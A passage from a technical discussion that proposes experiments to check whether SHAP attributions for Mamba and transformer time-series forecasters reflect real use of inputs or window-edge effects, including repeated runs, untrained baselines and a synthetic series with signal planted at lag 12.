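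Training each architecture five or ten times from different random starts would show whether the U is typical of Mamba or specific to one trained model. If the clock explanation is right, credit may move between t-23 and t-0 from run to run, since both contain what the model needs. Akamatsu and Yamanaka saw this kind of instability in their demand forecaster's attention. Runs with similar accuracy can also behave differently. In the nuclear study, four runs had similar average errors, but the number of badly failed forecasts ranged from 30 to 53 out of 1,100.

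A peak at the first input step in an untrained model would point to the architecture, as it did for transformers in Chowdhury's experiments. The absence of a peak would be less informative, since an edge effect could also develop during training. Each variable needs its own plot because SHAP gives more credit to inputs that differ more from the background, even in a random network.

**An artificial series.** Suppose one input, $u$, is random noise with variance 1, drawn afresh every hour, and the value to be forecast is

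$$y_t = 0.8\,u_{t-12} + 0.6\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is separate noise that also has variance 1. A model that ignores $u$ has a mean squared error of at least 1. A model that uses it perfectly reaches 0.36. If a trained Mamba gets close to 0.36, it must be using lag 12, since no other input contains that information. SHAP should then give nearly all the credit to t-11. Any credit at t-23 would be an error of the method or an effect of the window's edge. Running the same test on the transformer would show whether SHAP can find an older input in that architecture at all.

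For the same trained Mamba and the same 400 forecasts, one could average the signed hidden attention weights by lag and plot them next to the SHAP credit. If the weights also peak at t-23, and the peak moves to the oldest step when the window is 36 hours, an edge effect inside the layer is the likely cause. If the weights are flat while the SHAP credit is U-shaped, the peak must come from the inputs' content or from other parts of the network. Also measuring the error on artificial series, with the information planted at different lags, would give the weight, influence and accuracy at each position for one architecture.
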